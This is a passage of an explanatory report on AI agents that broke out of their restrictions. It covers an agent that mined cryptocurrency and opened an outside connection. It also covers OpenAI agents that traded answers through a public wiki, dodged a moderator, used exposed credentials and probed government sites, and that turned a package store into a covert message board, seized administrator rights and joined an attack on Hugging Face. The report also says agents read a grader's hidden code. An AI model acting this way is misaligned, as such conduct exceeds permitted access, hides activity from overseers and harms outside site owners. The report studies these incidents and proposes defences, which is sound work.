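*Let It Flow* (2025) is a technical report on ROME, an open-source agent model developed by a team affiliated with Alibaba. According to the report, an agent used the team's graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency, which means doing calculations in return for digital money. The agent mainly took computing power away from training rather than bringing in an outside resource, and this raised the team's costs.

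The team learned of the problem when Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, and some was probing the internal network. The team first suspected a badly configured network or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several runs.

To find the source, the team compared the times of the firewall alerts with its system records and the transcripts of training runs. The unusual traffic consistently coincided with particular runs in which the agent was using tools and executing code. The team read the model's logs for those runs and found the tool calls that had led to the network activity. In one case, the agent had opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. Someone outside could have used that connection to reach the machine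 despite the firewall's limits on incoming traffic, though the team did not report that anything came in this way.

Matching the times would be weak evidence on its own, because agents in a large training system run code almost constantly and any alert is likely to coincide with some run. The tool calls in the logs are much better evidence, but the report does not reproduce them. It also omits the dates, the number of runs involved, how much computing power was lost and whether the mining earned money. The basic account is fairly credible because the team had little to gain from admitting such a failure, but outsiders cannot check it.

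News coverage in March 2026 made the incident widely known but did not settle these questions. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) relied on the team's report, and neither the researchers nor Alibaba immediately responded to Axios' request for comment. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) also attributed the account to the researchers.

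Both outlets identify the agent as ROME, but the team's report is less clear. The team attributes the incident to reinforcement learning but describes it in a section about preparing training data, and they used several other models to produce such data. So the agent may have been ROME during its training, or another model generating training examples for ROME.

The cause is also uncertain. *Let It Flow* states that no prompt asked for mining or the outside connection, and that the tasks required neither. But agents also read files and other material that may contain malicious instructions, and the paper does not say whether the team ruled these out as the cause. It calls the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of training, which suggests that the behaviour served some purpose, but it does not explain how mining could have helped with a task.

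The worked example explains ROME's behaviour less well than the fetching of fixes, because a downloaded fix makes the hidden tests pass, while mining doesn't raise the score. If an agent mined cryptocurrency and also completed its task, a reward for the whole run could have strengthened both behaviours, which might explain why the mining continued but not why it began.

In response, the team tightened its restrictions and built new training examples. It placed security traps in otherwise ordinary tasks, such as a coding job that an agent could finish faster by changing protected system files, and paired these tasks with runs in which the agent completed the work safely.

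## Answers shared between runs through a public wiki

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents looking up statistics on the web copied answers from one another, whereas the coding agents in the last two sections mostly copied work that people had published. The OpenAI agents posted their answers on an almost abandoned German wiki, a website that visitors can edit, and other runs read them there. The researchers Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen found about 18,000 of these posts and made the practice public on 4 September 2026 in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*.

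### Five questions against the clock

The researchers inferred the task from what the agents wrote about it. A run usually had five rounds. The agent went through states or countries in a random order and had to find one figure for each. In one example, the agent believed it had 15 minutes and 44 seconds for the first question. It then had a break of 43 minutes and 30 seconds, during which it could think, search the web and run experiments without knowing the next question. It had only about a minute for each later question.

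The timing seems to favor agents that prepare during the break. An agent that had found the right table and written a program to read it could answer for any state in a minute, while one that had only looked up the first figure would probably run out of time.

Many agents had the same list of questions in the same order and went through it at different speeds. The Next Web's *OpenAI blocked its agents from posting* gives the example of an agent that posted the figure for Nevada, 20,369. Another agent received the Nevada question twenty minutes later and answered it instantly. The second agent didn't need a table or a program, so its answer doesn't show how well it had prepared.

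### Reading without writing

The task required the live web, so OpenAI could not cut these agents off from it, as a designer could in the date task. According to collusion.wiki, the agents could read the internet, but OpenAI had blocked them from writing to it.

Limiting agents to reading the web is a sensible boundary for a lookup task. It should keep runs independent, because an agent that can only read leaves nothing behind for the next one, although it can still find a test's answers online. The boundary failed because the old software behind DSE wiki accepted edits through requests that the sandbox treated as reading. The wiki was 25 years old and had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, so it had few regular users who might notice new ones.

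As well as answers, the agents shared a way around another of the sandbox's network restrictions. One agent posted it on 20 June, and 14 minutes later a second reported that it had worked. In the DeepMind swarm that Clark describes, knowledge of a fault in the grader spread about as quickly, but through a library that the designers had provided. OpenAI's designers had given these runs no way to communicate, so they had no reason to expect that one agent's discovery would weaken the sandbox for the others.

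### Six weeks of edits

The dates below come from collusion.wiki and from the programmer Simon Willison's summary, *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents make their first known attempts to edit a public wiki |
| 24 May | An agent edits DSE wiki for the first time; agents begin to post lists of useful links |
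| 2 June | A volunteer moderator notices the edits and cleans up the site |
| 16 June | Activity surges, and agents begin to write to each other directly |
| 19 June | An agent notices that the moderator is deleting pages in alphabetical order |
| 21 June | Visitors from OpenAI-related network addresses first appear in the site's records |
| 22 June | The edits stop abruptly |
| 26 June | Thirty-three OpenAI-related addresses visit the wiki |
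| 1–2 July | Agents make a last burst of edits on a different topic |

Agents made roughly 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, about three quarters of the total. Their first posts had mostly been lists of links, which can save a later run some searching, but the run still has to find the figure. Sharing finished answers seems to have become common only that week.

The Next Web reports that the wiki's moderator deleted about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400. He restored the front page nine times. One agent worked out the order in which he deleted pages and gave its backup pages names that would come last in the alphabet, and other agents copied the idea. After the agents stopped, he kept cleaning up for five weeks. Most of the earlier breaches spoiled a score or wasted a company's computing power, but this one also took weeks of work from someone who had nothing to do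 with the test.

### More sites

By 9 September, six groups of investigators had found more than ten sites besides DSE wiki that agents had used to communicate, according to the Reuters story quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Used At Least 10 More Sites For Unauthorized Communications* (2026). Reuters reported that these included a wiki that a Massachusetts teacher had set up for a chemistry course in 2008, the personal websites of two Polish technology workers and a hobbyist site about text-editing software.

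Most of these finds were small. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, counts close to 30 edits on the chemistry wiki between May and July, and more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites, where agents worked together on a question about cancer statistics in Iowa. She also reports that agents collected access keys that people had carelessly left on public pages, and used them to get crime figures from an FBI website. The figures were public, but the agents had no permission to use the keys.

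By then, volunteers had linked at least 14 sites to agents, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*. Nobody had independently confirmed much of this, and the volunteers had not traced most of the new sites to any company.

The activity also lasted longer than the six weeks on DSE wiki. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) studied the public records of a service that scans web pages for security threats. They found agents using it to get around access limits from at least 6 March, and similar activity as late as 16 September. During three ordinary lookup tasks, the agents also tried to break into websites that held the data they were looking up. One belonged to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government body. Cable and colleagues saw no sign that any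 of the three attempts succeeded, although their records are incomplete. They link two of the three attempts to the agents on the German wiki by their shared methods, targets and timing.

### How shared answers change a pass rate

Suppose that 100 runs attempt the same question one after another, and that each has a 5% chance of solving it alone. If the runs are isolated, about five of them pass. Now let the first successful run post its answer and every later run copy it. The tenth run, for instance, fails only if it and the nine before it would all have failed on their own. In general, with a chance *p* of success alone, run number *k* fails with probability (1 − p)^k. The average over *N* runs is:

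expected pass rate = 1 − [(1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … + (1 − p)^N] / N

The terms in the square brackets form a geometric series, so this simplifies to:

expected pass rate = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − (1 − p)^N) / (pN)

For p = 0.05 and N = 100, (1 − p)^N is about 0.006, and the expected pass rate is 1 − (0.95 × 0.994) / 5, or about 81%. On average 19 runs fail before one succeeds and all the rest pass, even though the model still solves the task on its own only 5% of the time.

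| Chance of solving it alone | 10 runs | 100 runs | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.3% | 37.2% | 90.1% |
| 5% | 23.8% | 81.1% | 98.1% |
| 20% | 64.3% | 96.0% | 99.6% |

When runs share answers, the number of runs can affect the score more than the choice of model. A model that solves the question 1% of the time would score 90% over 1,000 runs, while one that solves it 20% of the time would score 64% over ten. Sharing also shrinks the differences between models. Over 100 isolated runs, a model with a 20% solve rate would pass four times as often as one with a 5% solve rate, but with sharing they would score 96% and 81%.

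The usual error bars would also be far too narrow. The pass rate depends almost entirely on when the first success comes, which is luck. If the designer repeated the whole batch of 100 runs many times, the pass rate would vary with a standard deviation of about 19 points. An analyst who saw 81 passes in one batch and treated the runs as independent would report a standard error of about 4 points.

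The formula assumes that the runs take strict turns, that each has the same independent chance of succeeding until one posts the answer, and that the first run to succeed always posts it. It also assumes that the posted answer is correct and that every later run finds and uses it. On the actual wiki, runs overlapped and the moderator was deleting pages. Sharing can still have a large effect when few agents take part. If only a tenth of the later runs that needed the answer copied it, a tenth of the 76-point gain would remain, and the pass rate would be about 12.6% instead of 5%.

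Copying could also lower scores, since an agent that posts a wrong figure early may mislead others that would have found the right one. OpenAI has the scores and transcripts needed to measure how sharing affected this task, but outsiders have only the posts. The 81% therefore illustrates how strong the effect can be and is not an estimate for these agents.

### What the researchers could see and what they inferred

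The researchers had the text and time of each edit, the name its author had chosen, and some information about where the traffic came from. They could also recover most deleted pages from the edit history. These records are enough to establish that agents exchanged answers and advice. They are also good evidence that many agents knew about the restrictions, since the agents discussed how to get around them.

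The researchers did not have the models' written reasoning, their scores or OpenAI's instructions to them, so collusion.wiki calls its account of the task and its rules a "best guess". They also do not know whether the agents were being trained or tested. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) describes the setting as probably a test of hacking ability, but that fits the posts poorly because the questions were about ordinary statistics.

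The number of agents is also uncertain. Ars Technica counts 3,700 different names, but one agent could use several names, and two agents could choose the same one.

Before OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own, several clues pointed to the company. Roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. About 98.5% of nearly 17,000 edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI often uses, according to ictbusiness.biz's *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. Neither clue is strong alone, because Azure has many other customers and agents can be wrong about who made them. For example, *We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, 2026) describes agents on the Chinese company Tencent's cloud platform that sometimes called themselves Claude, probably by mistake.

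The researchers infer that OpenAI stopped the agents, because the edits ended a day after visitors from OpenAI-related addresses appeared. The agents could also have reached the end of a scheduled job. Cable and colleagues found that similar traffic through the scanning service collapsed on the same day. The wiki's moderator had no influence over that service, so his deletions cannot explain both changes.

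Nobody outside OpenAI knows how so many runs came to use the same obscure site. Willison suggests that if the agents were in training, reinforcement learning may have built knowledge of the wiki into the model, so agents in new runs could go straight to it. The mechanism from the last section makes this plausible, because rewarding a run that passed with a copied answer could also reinforce any posting the agent did in that run, even though posting didn't improve that run's score. Cable and colleagues find the growing sophistication between November 2025 and June 2026 consistent with learning over one or more training runs, but say this does not prove that such learning occurred. They are also less confident that the activity from November came from the same agents.

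Clark expects agents to create their own means of communication more often as they become more capable. The agents on Tencent's platform are a partial counterexample. Between 28 September and 8 October 2026, many of them worked in parallel on questions about places in China, and some used exposed credentials from other sites. They also seemed to share inputs, as OpenAI's agents had, but Eicher and colleagues found no evidence of collaboration. The agents may have communicated somewhere the researchers did not look, but the case suggests that running many agents on similar questions is not enough to make them share answers.

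### The dispute over disclosure

OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, a day after the researchers and Reuters had published their accounts. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that the company accepted that its agents had used wikis as improvised message boards. OpenAI considered this a case of misalignment, in which an AI system fails to follow human intentions, and similar to cases it had already disclosed. It also argued that the industry had no standard for reporting such events. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, points out that OpenAI did not say what it had known or when.

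Reuters had reported that OpenAI officials learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet while they dealt with the July attack on Hugging Face. Four people told Reuters that others inside the company, including legal advisers, resisted attempts to widen the investigation. OpenAI replied that claims that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation were false. Willison, who quotes these passages, calls the denial narrow and sees no sense in hiding something when the evidence was on dozens of public websites. Larsen, one of the four researchers, told Axios that OpenAI should have reported the incident immediately.

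OpenAI's explanation is accurate but limited. It had no American legal duty to report, but it could have published a short notice without an industry standard, and doing so in June could have helped the owners of other sites recognise what was happening to them. The company's report on the Hugging Face attack came out on 26 August, two months after the visits from OpenAI-related addresses, and did not mention the wiki. In OpenAI's defence, the researchers think that a separate group of agents carried out that attack. The visits also show only that somebody connected with the company had seen the site by 21 June, not that its leaders understood the scale of the problem then.

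After the Hugging Face attack, members of Congress Pat Ryan and Greg Casar had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events, and that lawmakers should expand them because voluntary disclosure has limits.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe ones within two. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported promptly. It is also unclear which deadline applied. The EU code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, but a wiki full of agents'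 messages is not clearly either (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*).

OpenAI said in a statement on 5 September that it was "past time" to define reporting standards, and on 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The framework sets out which examples the company will report, how it decides on disclosure and what each report will contain. OpenAI released it with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) says the company was also introducing a new internal process for raising safety issues.

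The framework addresses the complaint that OpenAI had no procedure, but Johnston's objection still applies because the framework is voluntary. OpenAI can change it, and other developers need not follow it. A week later, the Australian prime minister announced that OpenAI agents had got into several government websites. OpenAI acknowledged its involvement, and Cable and colleagues think these intrusions probably overlap with the attempts they had found.

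### Closing the channel

The easiest change would be to give each run its own order of questions, but this would delay the sharing more than prevent it. Agents that are behind others on the same list would lose their steady advantage, though posted answers would still help any run that later met the same question. Suppose each run draws five of the fifty US states at random and posts all five answers. Each run has a 90% chance of missing any given state, so after *k* runs the wiki would hold the figures for an average of 1 − 0.9^k of the states. That is 65% after ten runs and 90% after 22.

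The order would also have to be unpredictable. Some agents tried to predict which questions were coming, though The Next Web reports that this mostly did not help. Asking each run for a different statistic would protect the answers better. Agents could still pass on useful sources and methods. The designer would also have to make the questions equally hard, or the scores would be difficult to compare.

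A second approach is to keep agents away from any site where they can leave something for others. Blocking known wikis would not be enough, because agents also used personal websites and text-sharing pages. An allow-list of statistical sites would be safer, because the designer can check each one before the runs begin. But it would remove part of the task, since agents would no longer have to decide which of many sources to trust. If the task requires the open web, the designer can at least watch for many supposedly separate runs visiting the same obscure page.

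Using recorded web pages, like the stored documents in BrowseComp-Plus, would close this channel most completely, because no request would reach a real website. *Towards a Realistic Long-Term Benchmark for Open-Web Research Agents* (2024) had proposed something similar two years earlier. It suggested observing agents on the live web, recording what they encountered, including the pitfalls, and then building simulated tasks that closely imitate it.

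A question about one figure for each of fifty states suits this method because the designer can store the whole table along with some misleading sources. Interactive databases are harder to record, since each query may produce a different page and nobody can save them all. Saved copies also go out of date, though this matters little if the correct answers come from the same day as the pages.

Recorded pages protect only the sandbox's web access. Agents that install software still need a package store, and by May 2026 other OpenAI agents had begun leaving messages for one another in OpenAI's package store.

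## A package store that became a message board during training

Most programs use packages, bundles of ready-made code that other people maintain. Programmers usually download them from public registries. A package store is a server that keeps copies of packages for one organisation. When a program requests a package, the store supplies its copy if it has one. Otherwise it downloads the package from the public registry and keeps a copy for the next request.

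In May 2026, OpenAI's agents began leaving notes for one another in the company's package store. Within two weeks, some had used the store to reach the internet. Most of this happened in training runs that OpenAI had intended to keep separate.

### One store for many sandboxes

OpenAI ran Artifactory, a package store from the software company JFrog, on its own servers. If a sandbox can contact a public registry directly, the same connection might carry other traffic. Sending installations through an internal store reduced direct contact with the outside and made installation more reliable. Some tasks also had a web cache, a separate service that supplied web pages under central controls.

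The store had its own internet access, which it needed to download new packages. IANS's *Black Hat* (2026), a security firm's report on a conference talk by two OpenAI employees, calls it the only system in the agents' environment with such access, which would be true of tasks without the web cache. So a sandbox with no internet connection could still send requests to a server that had one.

OpenAI also gave many runs the same credential for the store. The runs needed it to install packages, but it also let them write files. Suppose the date task runs in a hundred sandboxes at once, all with this credential. The store treats them as a single user, so it can't keep one run's files private from the other 99. Runs of different tasks can read the files too if they use the same credential. Sharing the credential makes it harder to trace a file to the run that wrote it, although OpenAI had wanted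 its network controls to show what each model was doing.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *What Happened* that the agents should not have had write access at all, let alone access they could find by accident. The criticism is fair because an agent that only installs packages does not need to upload files.

### The first notes

On 8 May, a training task required an agent to complete a spreadsheet using material behind several Google Drive links. The sandbox had no internet access, so the agent could not open them. After reasoning for a long time, it tried to make the package store fetch the material. The attempt failed but left a file in the store.

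Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), which covers the same conference talk, describes the task as a cybersecurity evaluation and reports that this agent left a note for others. OpenAI's technical report, published three weeks later, describes a spreadsheet task and dates the first message to 12 May. OpenAI's report is probably more reliable. It also lists a file that agents wrote to the store on 20 April. This model's training began only on 7 May, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), so agents probably discovered more than once that they could write to the store.

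On 12 May, the agent needed a protein database file that was missing from its environment. Another run might have had a copy, so the agent left a request in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" In the reasoning OpenAI published, it considered asking whether anyone had found the file and added "but likely no".

The next day, another agent in the same training experiment needed the same file. This agent had the web cache and searched the web for the file's name and contents. It then guessed that the exercise might come from Hugging Face and looked there using a user's publicly exposed access token. Both runs probably lacked the file because of the same mistake in preparing the task. If so, other runs of that task could not have supplied it. OpenAI does not report any reply that supplied the file.

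The practice of leaving notes spread anyway. Also on 13 May, agents exploring the store began to find requests of this kind and add their own. The store had become a cross-run channel. The agents had created it using a credential that OpenAI had given them and a function that the store offered, so fixing every known fault in the software would not have prevented these first notes.

OpenAI later found a similar pattern in rare cases elsewhere in its training. One agent wrote something to a shared service, often to store information for itself or to test how the service worked. Another agent found it, inferred that other agents were present, and started using the service to collaborate. In an example OpenAI made up to illustrate real cases, an agent gives its answer to question 12 and asks for the answer to question 19 within a web address on a shared index page.

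OpenAI believes the behaviour grew out of legitimate training in teamwork. For some tasks, it gives agents a tool for delegating work to other agents and exchanging messages with them, and collaboration helps them earn reward. The agents may have carried the habit over to tasks where the tool was switched off. This explanation is plausible, but a comparison with a model that had never trained with the tool would be much stronger evidence.

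OpenAI examined one model's training run, which included a great many attempts at tasks. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant during the run, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. By the end, more of the messages could affect the result of another attempt.

### From notes to internet access

The store already sent requests to outside addresses to download packages. By 26 May, agents had found a flaw that let them choose other destinations for these requests, so they could import material from the web into a sandbox that OpenAI had cut off from it.

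The agents relied partly on information from the message board, but it is unclear how much this helped. According to IANS, after the breakthrough in May they posted the technique there for others to reuse, but OpenAI's timeline dates the first evidence of agents explicitly sharing the details to 26 June, a month later. The earlier messages may have contained hints rather than full instructions.

As on the German wiki, one agent's discovery weakened the sandbox for the others. Eric Wallace, one of the two OpenAI speakers, said that a model that gets past a restriction "can leave the door open for other agents".

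Agents in an unrelated workload also misused the web cache on 26 May. They found six exposed Hugging Face tokens and used them to create a repository, then built a small program on the site that passed on their web requests. The program was working 49 minutes after their first recorded write to Hugging Face. They first used it to search Google for the identifier of a file they had tried to download. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity led to the later attack. As with the German wiki, a service meant to give agents web content also let them change an outside site.

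On 11 June, OpenAI began training another experimental model, which it called "highly persistent". Willison points out that this model had access to the same store and could benefit from messages that earlier models had left. The store therefore connected separate training projects as well as runs within one project. If the new model earned more reward than its predecessor, some of the difference could have come from those messages.

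### Broken tasks

Both tasks that led to the first messages were impossible because the agent could not obtain material they required. OpenAI's technical report states that the company did not mean to create such a task. IANS writes that OpenAI gave the model a set of "impossible" tasks as part of training, which could make this sound deliberate.

OpenAI tries to repair faulty training tasks but says it cannot easily ensure that every problem is solvable as intended. It blames unstable infrastructure and subtle configuration errors, combined with the scale of training. A task can also pass a check and break later, for example when a server stops responding or somebody moves a linked file.

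One unit of DeepSeek's platform serves about three million sandboxes a day. If one in 10,000 contained a broken task, 300 agents a day would get stuck. If 1% of those agents left a note in shared storage, three new notes would appear each day and stay until somebody removed them. These two rates are invented, but they show how a message board can grow even when almost every run goes as intended.

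OpenAI found that agents were especially likely to probe and exploit their environments when the expected tools or internet access were missing or faulty. When a task can't be completed as intended, only an agent that finds another way can earn the reward, so training reinforces that method, as it did with downloaded bug fixes.

In response, OpenAI is expanding the use of graders that reward agents for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. How much reward stopping earns matters a great deal. Suppose eight agents try an impossible task. One cheats and scores 1, while seven stop and report the fault. The formula from the date task gives these advantages, leaving out the tiny constant:

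| Reward for stopping | Group mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of cheating | Advantage of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.6 | −0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.17 | +2.6 | −0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Half credit for stopping makes no difference here, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it out. If some of the other agents had failed without cheating, half credit would help, because stopping would score higher than failing, but cheating would still score highest. For stopping to be the better choice, the grader has to detect the cheat and score it lower than stopping.

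Rewarding agents for stopping may also teach them to call a task broken when it is merely hard. Developers can't always tell the difference, or they would have repaired the broken tasks already. One solution is to break some tasks on purpose, so that the developer knows the correct response to them.

### Other shortcuts that earned reward

The agent described earlier that copied a hidden software library was allowed to send inputs to the library and observe the outputs, so that it could check its own version. A flaw in this setup also let it write files into the library's environment, and it used this to read the code. The agent noted a possible "grading integrity issue" in its reasoning but concluded, "We just need solve. Fine."

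As with the second chess engine, the designers had supplied this resource for a different use. They wanted the agent to use examples to work out how the library behaved, but reading the code made that unnecessary.

The instructions for the agent with the social media post gave the exact time the post had to show, noon on 22 April 2025, so the agent had no answer to look up. It lacked only the ability to set that time, which it gained by taking full control of the machine. A grader that checked only the post would have passed the agent.

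To find out how common such behaviour was, OpenAI used AI monitors to review the reasoning, actions and final outputs in millions of past runs. It found that cheating had risen over the training runs that contributed to the July incident. In the vast majority of cases, the agents found answers on public websites or in version history, as other developers' search and coding agents had done. Attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure also rose during one of the training runs.

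OpenAI did these reviews afterwards, so improvements to the monitors during training are unlikely to explain the rise. However, the monitors rely partly on a model's written reasoning, so a model that described its plans more openly would appear to cheat more. OpenAI says that reinforcement "may have contributed" to the behaviour in July. The Qwen team's experiment is better evidence of cause because it compared training with and without a penalty for shortcuts.

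### The missed warnings

Around 26 May, about six weeks before OpenAI took the store offline, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI did not close the channel in response.

On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws, found a flaw that let them turn the shared credential into administrator rights over the store. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which the evaluation group METR carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, describes the transcript of the first agent believed to have gained this access. That agent had also discovered a board where agents on different tasks were helping one another. Over the next few days, agents created their own administrator accounts and installed add-ons that let them run commands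 on the store's server.

A security monitor raised an alert on 27 June because something was scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to the ExploitGym test and found that agents were using the package store as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

OpenAI does not explain that decision. Scanning may have seemed normal in a test of hacking skill, and the staff may not have known about the earlier observations in May. But the agents were scanning OpenAI's own research network, and the test was supposed to measure attacks on particular programs. Stopping the test would have meant losing some time and computing power, a small loss even given only what the staff knew then.

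The test continued for another week. Late on 4 July, the agents used the store so heavily that it became unavailable. OpenAI's monitors raised an alert the next day, and responders found an unauthorised account, the add-ons and other changes. WIRED notes that OpenAI has not explained the delay between the outage and the alert.

The leaders in charge of the response still did not know about the board or understand its importance. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, later wrote that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point". His statement is consistent with OpenAI's report, but other employees had known since May, and responders had described the board in June. WIRED asked why they had not passed this on, and a spokesperson said only that, with hindsight, an earlier response would have been possible.

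Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI goes further, alleging that the company "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. The May observation may simply not have reached the right people. The June decision is harder to defend as an oversight, because staff had correctly identified what the agents were doing and let them continue. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to a faster response, and in its shorter account that they "should have".

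### Why the repairs left the channel open

On 5 July, OpenAI took the store offline, preserved its contents for the investigation and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt store was running early the next day, and OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw that had allowed administrator access. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new store failed that afternoon.

Each repair dealt with something the agents had done, but none of them separated the runs.

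| Repair | What it removed or blocked | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the shared credential from new runs | The access agents had used to write their first notes | Requests that needed no credential |
| Blocking the faulty parts of the store | The known route to administrator rights | Flaws that OpenAI had not yet found |
| Restricting the kinds of request | Some earlier ways of misusing the store | Permitted requests that still left a trace |
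| Rebuilding the store | The agents' accounts, add-ons and old notes | One store that many runs shared |

News reports based on the August talk describe OpenAI clearing the message board as one of its repairs. According to OpenAI's later account, the notes disappeared as a side effect of the rebuilding. The later account fits better with Stuckey's statement, since his team could hardly have deliberately removed a board it did not know about. It may also explain why the repairs focused on the break-in and left communication between runs largely untouched.

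The old notes had been ordinary files. After the repairs, agents could still make the store create folders, and by 8 July they were writing messages in the folder names. According to METR, this took only the permissions needed to install packages. On another board earlier in July, agents had requested web pages with invented names, and the store recorded each name where other agents could read it.

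The underlying problem is that a package store that keeps copies changes as people use it. Each run that requests a new package leaves an entry, and METR reports that agents could see from these entries what other agents were installing, even before any of them tried to communicate. Artifactory was not specifically designed to hide users' activity from each other, and its normal users are colleagues with little reason to keep their installations secret.

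For runs to be independent, what the store returns to one run must not depend on what another run has done:

response to run B = f(B's request, fixed contents)

In OpenAI's store, the response also depended on earlier requests from run A. Blocking particular messages cannot fully remove that dependence. Even if a store accepts only the names of real packages, choosing one package out of 1,024 conveys up to 10 bits (log₂ 1,024 = 10). Two such choices could convey any number up to about a million, more than enough for the Nevada figure that the wiki agents shared.

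A safer design gives each run its own copy of the store, or fills a shared store in advance and prevents runs from changing it. Separate copies take more storage, and a fixed store fails when an agent needs a package the designer did not foresee, which would create more impossible tasks like those that led to the problem. OpenAI removed Artifactory from its research sandboxes, but only after the attack on Hugging Face.

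The July repairs also left the models unchanged. On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its security tests with agents from a model that had trained while the old board and the unintended internet access existed. These agents again shared a single package store, and they built the new board.

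## The July 2026 ExploitGym evaluation and the attack on Hugging Face

The security tests that OpenAI resumed on 7 July 2026 used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Over the next six days, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another traded findings through the package store, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August: OpenAI's technical report and the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, whose researchers worked on OpenAI's premises and analysed the agents' transcripts.

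### What ExploitGym measures

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 real flaws from ordinary programs, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the agent receives the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. A copy of the program runs in a separate sandbox, which also holds a flag, a secret string that the agent has no permission to read. The agent has to gain enough control over the program to read the flag.

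To pass, an agent needs a correct flag and the approval of a judge, a second AI agent that reads the transcript and decides whether the attack used the intended flaw. In the published tests, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 of those runs counted as successes. In the other 90, it had got in another way. OpenAI left the judge out of its own version, so any correct flag would have passed. The agents did not know this and spent much of July trying to satisfy the missing judge.

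Wang and colleagues do not have a working attack for every task, and some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. They see the missing solutions as an advantage, because solutions that nobody has written cannot leak. But without them, nobody can reliably identify the impossible tasks in advance. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the tasks (22%). METR cites an estimate by the benchmark's designers that 30 to 40% are impossible with the intended flaw. Both figures could be right, because OpenAI's version would count a task as solved even if the agent used a different flaw.

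### Why the safeguards were off

OpenAI ran the ExploitGym tests without the filters that protect its public products, because it wanted to know the most its models could do so that it could choose suitable safeguards before a release. With the filters on, ExploitGym would measure the filters more than the model. When Wang and colleagues switched them back on for GPT-5.5, the filters stopped the model before its first tool call in 88% of runs, and in the rest the model made no progress towards an attack.

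OpenAI also gave some agents much larger reasoning budgets than its products allow, with good reason, because a short test can understate a model's ability. Wang and colleagues normally stopped each run after two hours, but in a longer trial Claude Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well past that point. A longer run also gives a stuck agent more time to explore, and OpenAI found that agents with larger budgets were more likely to use the message board.

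Neither argument explains why OpenAI left out its other protections. The agents ran without the monitors that read a model's reasoning, and without the standing instructions to stay within bounds that OpenAI gives its public coding agent. Monitoring a model's reasoning does not lower its score. Instructions might, but an instruction to leave other companies' systems alone would still allow the agents to attack the test program.

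Two models took part in the attack. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents ran the highly persistent research model, which had trained while the earlier board was in use, and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI never intended to release the research model, which is similar in size to GPT-5.6 Sol but was trained specifically for persistence and collaboration between agents.

### How many agents took part

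OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days. On the evening of 8 July, one of them concluded that its task was impossible and left a request for help in the package store. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. OpenAI started more sets of agents on 10 and 11 July, and these found the store already in heavy use as a message board.

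The main figures come from METR's analysis of the board and the transcripts.

| Figure | Basis |
|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents on the board | OpenAI searched its transcripts for the board's location and found 1,074 runs of the research model and 122 of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Over 70,000 messages and files | METR sorted 1.2 million entries into about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, most of them sent in many pieces, and estimated how many more the unsorted entries contained |
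| About 700 agents in the attack | METR used AI models to classify what each agent did |
| Over 90% of 533 agents | METR counted how many agents joined the attack out of those that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began |

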